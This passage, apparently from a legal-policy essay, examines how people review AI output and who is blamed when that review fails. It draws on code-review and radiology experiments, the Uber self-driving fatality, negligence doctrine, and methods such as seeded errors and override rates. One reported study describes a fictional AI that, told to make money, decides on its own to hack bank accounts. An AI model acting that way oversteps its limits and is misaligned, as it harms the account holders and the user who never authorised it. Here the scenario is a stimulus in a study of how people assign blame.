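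In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed what 36 people checked when an agent wrote code for them. Each participant knew at least basic Python and had the agent write six short programs. Two of the programs were correct, two visibly failed a test, and two passed the supplied tests but had a hidden bug that broke a stated requirement. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could question the agent, inspect the code and run it on their own examples. They moved on from a program once it passed the tests and they were satisfied.

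They found and fixed the hidden bug in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did more than run the required tests. But they often reran an example that came with the task or asked the agent to check its own work, and they tended not to check requirements that the example didn't cover. For instance, one program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but a hidden bug made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the bug, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero.

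A benefits officer who does only a plausibility check makes the same mistake, and might still feel thorough.

In 14 of the 43 failures, participants examined a risk specific to the task but chose the wrong risk, misread a result that exposed the bug, or noticed the bug but failed to fix it. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden bugs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

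A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden bugs when the previous program had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when they had reviewed one correct program between the failure and the bug. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence that vigilance fades this quickly.

The tasks were also short, and the bugs were artificial. Success rates ranged from 8% on one program to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to how often people would catch errors in other work. The finding that people were confident after an inadequate check is more likely to apply elsewhere, since it fits the results with chatbots.

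### Limited capacity, lack of time, or a choice not to check

Reviewers may miss errors because they cannot find them, do not have time to look, or do not think a system that is usually right is worth checking. The experiments best support a combination of limited capacity and choice. People choose to check lightly because the output looks reliable, and they often cannot tell when a light check is not enough.

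In some workplaces, reviewers have too little time to review. No doctor can read a patient's record in the 1.2 seconds that ProPublica reported at Cigna. But people also failed when they had twelve minutes per patient, or no time limit on a puzzle. A cap on caseloads would give the officer with forty claims a day time to review them carefully, and the other remedies would achieve little without one. But a cap would not ensure that the officer used that time to open the file.

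Limited capacity explains why beginners did so much worse with mammograms and with code. The law can require competent reviewers, as the AI Act does, and take into account whether they still practise the task without AI. This helps only up to a point, because even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggested rating was wrong. If an error can't be seen in any single file, as is often the case with discrimination, the law must require someone to examine the results across many cases.

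Checking lightly can be reasonable. Suppose one draft in 50 is wrong, a full review takes 30 minutes, and reviews catch 80% of the errors. The agency then spends about 31 hours of review for every error it catches. If the system improves until only one draft in 500 is wrong, the figure rises to more than 310 hours, which the agency might spend better on difficult claims. But the officer's interests differ from the claimant's. The claimant may lose a year's income through a wrong refusal, while the officer saves half an hour by not checking and will probably never hear about the mistake.

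Several findings suggest that people knowingly accept some risk of error by checking less when little is at stake. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. Puzzle solvers rejected twice as many wrong answers when they had money at stake and learned their results. However, most of the programmers who missed a bug were confident that their program met every requirement, which suggests that they were not knowingly accepting a risk. The experiments also used systems that were wrong far more often than a good commercial product would be, so they cannot show whether light checking is sensible when errors are rare.

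If reviewers are choosing not to check, the law can penalise them or their employers for it. Penalties will have less effect on reviewers who believe they have already checked properly. Those reviewers may first need to find out how often they are wrong. In the puzzle experiment, people who earned money for correct answers and learned of each mistake immediately still followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers.

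## Who is to blame when the human check fails?

A reviewer who believes they checked an AI's output properly can still be to blame for the harm it causes. Blame depends partly on the degree of fault the law requires and partly on whether someone else made a proper check impossible. Prosecutors and accident investigators had to consider both after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

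### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A Volvo that Uber was testing in autonomous mode approached at 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes what happened. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency, and relied on the operator to intervene. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

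The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The company told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

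Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Polk (2019), the attorney for a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber. She wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

Local prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the two sides still disagreed about her phone use. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal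 phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone.

### Degrees of fault

The law grades fault largely by the wrongdoer's state of mind. Suppose the benefits officer signs the AI's draft without reading it, and so refuses the woman with the spinal condition a payment she is entitled to. The officer had no reason to suspect that this particular draft was wrong.

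| Standard | What an accuser must prove | Does it cover this officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The officer wanted to deprive her of money she was due | No |
| Knowledge | The officer was practically certain that the refusal was wrong | No |
| Recklessness | The officer was aware of a serious risk that it was wrong, and took that risk without good reason | Only if the risk had crossed the officer's mind |
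| Negligence | A reasonable officer would have noticed the risk and checked | Probably |
| Strict liability | The refusal was wrong and caused her loss | Yes, and it would cover a careful officer too |

Inattention can therefore be a defence to one accusation and the basis of another. In England, a claim of misfeasance in public office requires proof that the official knew they were acting unlawfully or was recklessly indifferent to whether they were. An officer who trusted the draft without thinking about it has a good defence. But negligence is an objective standard, like Rule 11 for American lawyers, so the same officer's honest belief is not a defence to it.

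Inattention can be a serious crime. During an eye operation, the anaesthetist John Adomako failed to notice for several minutes that a tube supplying oxygen had come loose, and the patient died. In 1994 the House of Lords upheld his conviction for manslaughter. To convict him, the jury had to find his negligence bad enough to be criminal.

Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Arizona, negligent homicide requires a gross failure to perceive a serious risk, while endangerment requires the person to be aware of the risk and disregard it. She therefore admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind, but for an offence that does not include causing a death.

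Strict liability seems harsh on an individual reviewer, because someone who read every page would be as liable as someone who read none. It is easier to justify for a company, which can spread the cost of errors across its customers and decide how much checking to pay for.

### Wilful blindness

A standard that requires knowledge gives people a reason to avoid finding things out. Courts reduce this incentive by treating *wilful blindness* as knowledge. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a case about a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer. The company asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not mention that it had copied the design. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they

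- believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
- take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

This rarely covers a reviewer who doesn't check. If one draft in 50 is wrong, the officer can reasonably believe that any given draft is 98% likely to be right, and so doesn't believe that an error is highly probable. It would be different if colleagues had warned the officer that the system nearly always cuts phrases like "on a good day" from claimants' statements, and the officer had stopped opening the statements to avoid seeing what had been cut.

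Wilful blindness may fit managers better than officers. An officer who signs 40 drafts a day for 220 days signs 8,800 a year, of which about 176 are wrong at a 2% error rate. The officer doesn't know which ones are wrong, but a manager who has seen an audit knows roughly how many are. A manager who cancels an audit because the results are likely to be bad is taking a deliberate step to avoid learning them. A court might still require knowledge about a particular decision, which neither the officer nor the manager has.

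Legislatures can close more of the gap by penalising recklessness. The US False Claims Act penalises people who knowingly submit false bills to the federal government, and it defines "knowingly" to include reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate ignorance. A doctor who signs an AI billing system's bills unread, knowing that it often exaggerates, could be liable even if they did nothing to avoid learning the truth.

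### Accepting a workload that makes judgement impossible

A reviewer who was too overloaded to think about the case that went wrong may still be to blame for getting into that position. Lawyers call this *prior fault*. In 1956 New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of Emil Decina, whose car killed four children after he had a seizure at the wheel. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive alone.

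By the same reasoning, a doctor who agrees to sign off 400 scans in a shift may be at fault as soon as they agree. American lawyers already have a similar professional duty. In 2006 the American Bar Association advised public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, to refuse new cases if they have too many to represent their clients competently.

Blaming reviewers for prior fault, such as taking on more cases than they could properly check, is fair only if they could foresee the problem and had a real choice. A senior doctor can usually refuse an unmanageable workload. A junior benefits officer who must close 40 claims a day or lose the job has much less choice, and most of the prior fault lies with whoever set the quota. Prior fault also doesn't prove that the reviewer knew about the particular error, so it supports an accusation of recklessness or negligence better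 than one that requires knowledge.

Both Vasquez and Uber made relevant decisions before the car reached Herzberg. Vasquez had put her phone by the centre console at the start of the trip. Uber had taken away the second operator, who might have noticed that Vasquez was not watching. NHPR reports that Vasquez's lawyer told the judge a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car.

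### How much checking is reasonable?

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, and American judges sometimes decide this by weighing costs and benefits. The best-known example is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The attendant its owner employed had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and had to bear part of the loss.

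Under the *Learned Hand test*, a person must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

When a precaution makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, P is how much it lowers the probability of harm. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns. One return in 100 contains an error that costs the client $20,000. An accountant could check each return for $30 and would catch half of these errors. The check lowers the chance of the loss by 0.5 percentage points, which saves an average of 0.005 × $20,000 = $100 per return. That is more than the $30 the check costs, so the firm is negligent if it skips the check.

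Now suppose the AI improves until only one return in 1,000 contains such an error. If the accountant still catches half of them, the check saves $10 on average, and a reasonable firm could stop doing it. The saving would probably be lower, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The standard of care therefore relaxes as AI improves, at least for this kind of check. But if a second AI system could find the same errors for $2 per return, the firm would have to use it. Human checks also remain worthwhile for much longer where an error could kill someone. If the loss were $10 million instead of $20,000, the same reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be worth $5,000.

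A duty to decide personally does not relax in this way. The order in *Morgan* was void no matter how likely its livestock charges were to be right. An officer who signs a decision without reading it could eventually stop being negligent, but the decision would be just as invalid.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin doubts that the test works well for AI. One example is a hospital system that detects tumours from patterns no human can see. No amount of effort would let a doctor verify its output, so B is effectively infinite and the doctor is not negligent. Htin worries that courts will infer negligence from the accident itself, in hindsight, when they cannot say what a reasonable operator would have done.

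The worry about hindsight is reasonable, but the burden is infinite only if we consider a single precaution. The hospital could have tested the system on patients whose diagnoses it already knew, or ordered a biopsy before operating. These precautions impose ordinary burdens, and most are for the hospital to take, not the doctor.

### Can there be harm with nobody to blame?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if a machine learns, its manufacturer and operator cannot, in principle, predict its future behaviour, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society was left with a *responsibility gap*.

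His premise about prediction is plausible, but it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but can foresee that it will bite someone if it gets loose. Similarly, Uber only had to foresee that its experimental system would sometimes fail to recognise a person in the road, not that it would misclassify Herzberg. It employed an operator because of that risk.

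Developers might still argue that the way their system failed was too strange to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article listed by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, responds that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' own choices, since they often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making a system easy to interpret. It therefore proposes that US courts relax the foreseeability requirement when autonomous AI agents injure people. Courts would recognise a duty of care for whole categories of cases, but would still examine the facts before finding that a developer had breached it.

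That would narrow the gap in civil law. The gap is more serious in criminal law because offences often require knowledge, which may be missing when a commander's officers all honestly trusted the machine.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven replied in 2018 that people can prevent responsibility gaps by designing systems to stay under *meaningful human control*. Diplomats had used the phrase about weapons, and the philosophers gave it a more precise meaning with two conditions:

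- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can meet these conditions without a person steering. A driverless car could satisfy tracking if it reliably braked for pedestrians wherever they crossed, as its designers would want, but Uber's car failed to do this. Whether it satisfied tracing is more debatable. Vasquez knew that she had to watch the road, but she may not have known how the system would treat someone outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers knew the system far better but were not in the car.

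The theory is more useful for designing a system than for assigning blame after an accident. If nobody met the tracing condition, the theory explains why there is a responsibility gap but doesn't identify who should be held responsible. Companies could also abuse the condition by training one employee thoroughly and holding that person responsible for everything.

### The person nearest the machine

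*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people blaming the wrong person when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated planes. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the plane stalled. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors on that model,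 but this plane still had the old ones.

The rules for certifying autopilots encouraged this view of the crash. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, so if the pilot then can't cope with the sudden handover, the failure counts as the pilot's alone.

Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. By contrast, Tempe's police chief suggested soon after Herzberg's death that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Television stations repeatedly showed a video of Vasquez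 looking down.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. In the Uber case the two largely coincided, since Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. Htin considers her a clear example of an operator who took the blame for a badly designed system, because people lose focus and look for stimulation when they have to monitor a machine that usually works.

That is only partly convincing. Research on vigilance explains why people miss things while they are watching, but Vasquez was hardly watching. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Her brakes and steering worked, so she had more control over the outcome than the Air France pilots had with their training. However, if her lawyers were right about the work phone, Uber had also given her something to read while she drove. Her conviction is less unfair than the lack of criminal consequences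 for the people who removed the second operator and left emergency braking to the one who remained.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the presence of AI changes how people judge the same human mistake. In an experiment with more than 1,300 people, researchers described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and was being sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports how often participants sided with the patient:

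- 56% of the time when the description did not mention AI
- 50% when an AI system had missed the bleed too
- nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were more lenient when they were told the AI's error rates. When the AI had also missed the bleed, only a third sided with the patient if they learned that 1% of the system's all-clear results were wrong, perhaps because this suggested that the bleed was hard to see. Participants were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had contradicted the AI if they knew that half of its alarms were false. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the error rates.

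The order of work also affects blame. In a follow-up with 282 participants, nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read a scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, had breached the duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Participants gave some credit for independent judgement, even though both readings were wrong. A hospital could exploit this by having radiologists hurry the first reading, since participants were not told how carefully the radiologist had looked.

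In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested Price, Gerke and Cohen's prediction that following usual care protects a doctor. Participants read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They rated the doctor's decision from one (least reasonable) to seven (most reasonable).

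| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose the patient received | Average rating by US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 |

A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose scored about the same as one who accepted the advice. If only usual care mattered, the first doctor would have scored clearly higher. The American results repeat those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). A group of 248 German doctors gave broadly similar answers, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

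People in these studies read short descriptions alone, while real jurors hear expert evidence and argue with one another. But lawyers also have to guess how jurors will react when deciding whether to settle a case. If doctors expect a jury to punish them for contradicting an AI that turns out to be right, they have a reason to agree with it even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, points out that patients then face unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety. Blaming individual reviewers could therefore make human checks less useful, because a reviewer who is afraid to disagree adds little to the AI's answer.

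### Blame between user, AI and developer

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a fictional bank theft. In one version, a user told an AI system to make money, and the system decided by itself to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' blame ratings averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, the averages were 47 for the AI and about 87 for the user.

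The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated the person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. People seem to assume that a human was freer to refuse. This assumption would count against a reviewer who signs an AI's draft, because the reviewer is the last human who could have refused.

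One version of the story added a developer who had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, while the user had left the system unsupervised. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the theft and blamed the user less than before, but their view of the AI hardly changed. A reviewer's lawyer might therefore benefit from telling the jury what the developer and the employer had failed to do. However, the story involved a deliberate theft, so the result may not apply to honest mistakes in an office.

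### Moving liability to employers and developers

The economic case for making organisations liable relies on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A benefits officer can catch one wrong refusal by reading the file, but the agency can change the quota for every officer, and the developer can stop the system from cutting claimants' sentences short at every agency that uses it. Organisations can also see patterns across thousands of cases and usually have the money to compensate people.

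Htin would keep negligence as the basis of liability but define it through three duties:

- *Deployers must make real collaboration possible.* An organisation would be negligent if it put a person in front of a system without designing the work around what people can do. A court might have judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, for example. Staff would also practise with failures, as pilots do.
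- *Developers must show that their system is robust.* If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.
- *Both must monitor the system after release and report failures.* Once a shared database contained a type of failure, developers could no longer call it unforeseeable, and would have to fix it.

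The first duty would have applied fairly directly to Uber, since the NTSB criticised the company's lack of measures against complacency. The second duty is weaker than it looks, because a developer could complete all the paperwork for a system that still fails.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability because strict liability would make developers pay for rare harms they could not have foreseen, which might discourage innovation and open-source work. But under negligence, someone who loses $20,000 to a one-in-a-thousand error gets no compensation if everyone took reasonable care. The *Learned Hand* calculation suggests that this will happen more often as errors become rarer.

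The EU has chosen strict liability for some of these harms. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. It also helps victims who would find it excessively difficult to prove how a complex system harmed them. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so someone wrongly refused a benefit by an AI could not use it to recover the money.

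### Would reviewers still check?

If the employer always pays, a reviewer may have less reason to read the file. This objection has some merit, particularly when a professional controls their own workload and chose not to read it. Removing a surgeon's or an engineer's personal liability would also remove one reason for them to refuse unsafe work.

But employees can be liable as well as their employers. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English lorry driver carelessly reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father and then recovered the money from the son. Insurers later agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases, partly because the result caused an outcry. Employees rarely pay for their mistakes now, but they can still lose their jobs or licences. An employer that has to pay for errors also has a strong reason to find out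 who is not checking.

It is also unclear how much a sense of responsibility improves checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people generally accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car. But their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. The more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware of the road.

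The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* suggests that having a choice affects how responsible people feel. Its 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies, and an AI system left each of them with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Those with one action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one action did not hold the developer more responsible in turn, so in their view some of the responsibility fell on no one.

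They also made the best decisions, because the AI always left them the right action when there was one. An employer might sensibly design the job that way if the AI were as reliable as the one in the experiment. Blaming the overseer for a crash would then be hard to justify, and only the employer and the developer would have a real choice about how the drone behaved.

The experiment varied how much choice people had, not who would pay for a crash, so it does not directly test the objection about incentives. But it supports making a reviewer's legal liability depend on how much they could actually decide, as moral responsibility does in Sterz and colleagues' account. An agency that sets an impossible quota should then answer for most of the resulting errors.

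## How can engagement be secured and proved?

If a reviewer's liability depends on how much they could decide and how carefully they decided, someone has to be able to establish both. Nobody can observe another person's thinking, and American courts make it hard even to ask government officials what they were thinking.

### Questioning the decision-maker

The market agencies in the Kansas City stockyards dispute eventually questioned the Secretary of Agriculture under oath. They asked what he had discussed with his staff and how he had studied the record, which contained 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way. Justice Frankfurter wrote that examining a judge like this would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that courts owed the administrative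 process the same respect. He wrote that courts should assume cabinet officers, like judges, are "men of conscience and intellectual discipline".

The rule keeps officials from having to defend every decision in the witness box. But in 1936 the same Court had made the government answer the allegation that the Secretary never looked at the evidence. Since 1941, people who make that allegation have usually been unable to question the official, which is the most direct way of proving it. They must also overcome the *presumption of regularity*, under which courts assume that officials did their duty unless clear evidence shows otherwise.

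The Court allowed exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Judges may question officials who left no formal findings, but if findings exist, the challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A claimant whose refusal came with formal findings therefore needs evidence that the officer rubber-stamped the decision before she can question the officer about it.

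*Morgan* protects only government decision-makers from being questioned about their decisions. Borrowers' lawyers exposed robo-signing by questioning Jeffrey Stephan under oath, and Cigna's patients can question its staff. A benefits agency can also question its own officers. But an honest answer may still be wrong. For example, most of the programmers who missed a hidden bug were confident that they had checked properly. Proof therefore has to come mainly from the traces that a review leaves.

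### Time, opened files and later explanations

The time spent on a case is better evidence that an officer did not engage with it than that they did. If a log shows that a benefits officer had a 100-page file open for four seconds, the officer did not read it, but an officer who had it open for twelve minutes may have read it or been doing something else. If an employer sets a minimum time per case, officers will probably keep cases open just long enough to meet it. Short times can also mislead, because an experienced officer may need only a minute for a simple claim.

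A record of which documents the officer opened is more informative. If the officer never opened the statement of the woman with the spinal condition, and had no paper copy, they could not have noticed that the draft cut her words short. But the officer could open the statement without reading it, and a simple script could open every document in the file.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, suggest subtler measures: how long a user hesitates before deciding, how far they click into the evidence, and how complex their written objections to the AI are. They warn that careful reasoning and bewilderment can look the same in click logs. They would first compare these measures with eye movements, pupil size and brain activity in a laboratory. Nobody has yet done this for people who review AI drafts at work.

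Someone can also ask the officer to explain the decision, which is close to Ye's test of whether a person owns a judgement. But a careful officer may remember nothing after a month and 800 more claims, and a careless one given a day's notice can read the file for the first time or have an AI system prepare the answers. An unannounced interview about a randomly chosen claim, held on the afternoon of the decision, would be much harder to fake. The interviewer should ask something that the draft does not answer, such as how often the woman can walk 200 metres.

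### Written reasons after AI

Courts and agencies have traditionally relied on written reasons. Writing them takes effort, and a person who has to write a justification sometimes discovers that they don't have one. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, makes this argument for the American Civil Liberties Union, drawing on the law professor Andrew Ferguson. Having to write down why they stopped or searched someone reminds police officers of the limits on their power, and supervisors can see from the reports whether officers understand those limits.

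AI can now write the reasons as well. Draft One, made by the police technology company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a first-person report, which the officer edits and signs. A fluent, specific report used to be fairly good evidence that its author had thought about the incident, but an officer who uses Draft One may have done no more than sign the report.

One remedy is to keep the AI's draft so an auditor can see what the person changed. Axon's Draft One does not keep it. The digital rights group EFF reported in July 2025 that the draft disappears once the officer copies the text and closes the window. An Axon product manager said the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. In October 2025 California enacted a law that requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report.

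A saved draft is still ambiguous evidence of engagement. An officer may leave an accurate draft unchanged after reading it closely, or change "car" to "vehicle" just to appear engaged. Stanley prefers that the officer first record a spoken account of the incident, which a computer then transcribes and tidies. A benefits officer could also dictate two or three sentences about a claim before seeing the AI's draft. The recording would be better evidence than a page of polished reasons, provided the officer had no other AI tool available.

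### What an override rate can show

Suppose that 5% of the AI's drafts are wrong, and that a careful officer catches 80% of the errors and never changes a correct draft. The officer will override 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of drafts. If errors occur independently, the chance that this officer overrides nothing in 200 cases is

0.96²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

At forty claims a day, 200 cases is one working week. An officer who overrides nothing that week is almost certainly not checking carefully.

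Now suppose that only 0.2% of drafts are wrong. The same officer overrides 0.16% of all drafts, and the chance of no overrides in 200 cases is 0.9984²⁰⁰, or about 73%. A week without an override therefore shows almost nothing about whether the officer is careful. A careful officer would have to review about 1,870 drafts, which takes 47 working days, before the chance of having no overrides fell to 5%. It would take longer if the rarity of errors led the officer to catch a smaller share of them.

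An agency has to know how often the AI is wrong before it can interpret how often reviewers override it. It cannot learn this from the overrides, because if reviewers approve everything, the AI appears to make no mistakes. To find out, someone has to decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the AI's drafts.

Overrides are also easy to produce on demand. An officer whose manager expects a 4% override rate could change one draft in 25 at random. If 5% of drafts are wrong, about 95% of those changes would replace a correct decision with an incorrect one. An auditor should count the overrides and also check whether they were right.

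### Planting errors on purpose

*Seeded errors* are mistakes that an organisation plants in the work to see whether reviewers notice them. They help most when real errors are too rare for the override rate to be informative. In the benefits agency, the system could cut the words "on a good day" from a claimant's statement in a few drafts and record whether the officer restored them. The agency would have to stop any planted mistake from reaching a claimant.

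A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors an officer catches. An officer who catches 16 of 20 seeded errors scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%, so the officer could be missing fewer than one error in ten or about two in five. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%.

For years, airports have used software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. The software immediately shows the screener whether a suspicious object was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added an item to 2.9% of bags.

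The researchers asked how many planted items it takes to distinguish good screeners from lucky ones. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 took 481 items on average, while a typical screener saw 345 in six months. At the airport's planting rate, the officer with forty claims a day would see about one seeded error a day, so getting a score reliable enough to justify discipline might take nearly two years.

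Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them in covert tests. Across 1,184 of these tests, screeners found 79% of the items. This was a lower rate than for the planted images, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images will not necessarily catch 90% of real threats.

Some planted images look fake, which is part of the problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners and found that a threat lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray was easier to spot. About one image in six had this flaw, but it had little effect on the overall results. Without it, screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%.

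Artificial errors could distort a test of AI drafts much more. Police departments can set Draft One to insert silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. In *Reporting Live*, Axon describes these as "obvious errors" that the officer has to remove before submitting the report. These insertions catch officers who don't read the draft at all, but an officer who deletes the squirrel sentence may still miss a misquoted witness. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no" to even this modest test. According to EFF, a bug also let officers get around the product's reading checks on at least three occasions.

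A fair test must also include correct drafts. The airport data recorded only whether screeners caught the planted items, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored perfectly. A benefits officer who rejected every draft would likewise catch all the seeded errors, but would cause a great deal of harm.

Seeded errors may also make reviewers more attentive, because they make errors less rare and provide feedback reviewers would otherwise never get. Their main limitation as legal evidence is that they measure how well a reviewer catches errors overall, not whether the reviewer properly considered a particular case. An officer who catches 80% of seeded errors may not have opened the file of the woman with the spinal condition. She would need the record for her own case to show that the officer hadn't opened it.

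### Judging before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

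| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the number of correct answers, but they recovered less than half of the correct answers people lost by having the AI's advice. They made no difference to overall accuracy. The experiment found no significant difference between the designs, so it does not show that judging first works better than having to wait.

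Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking was not statistically significant. People who liked their system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An agency that chooses software by asking officers which version they prefer might therefore choose the one that makes them least careful.

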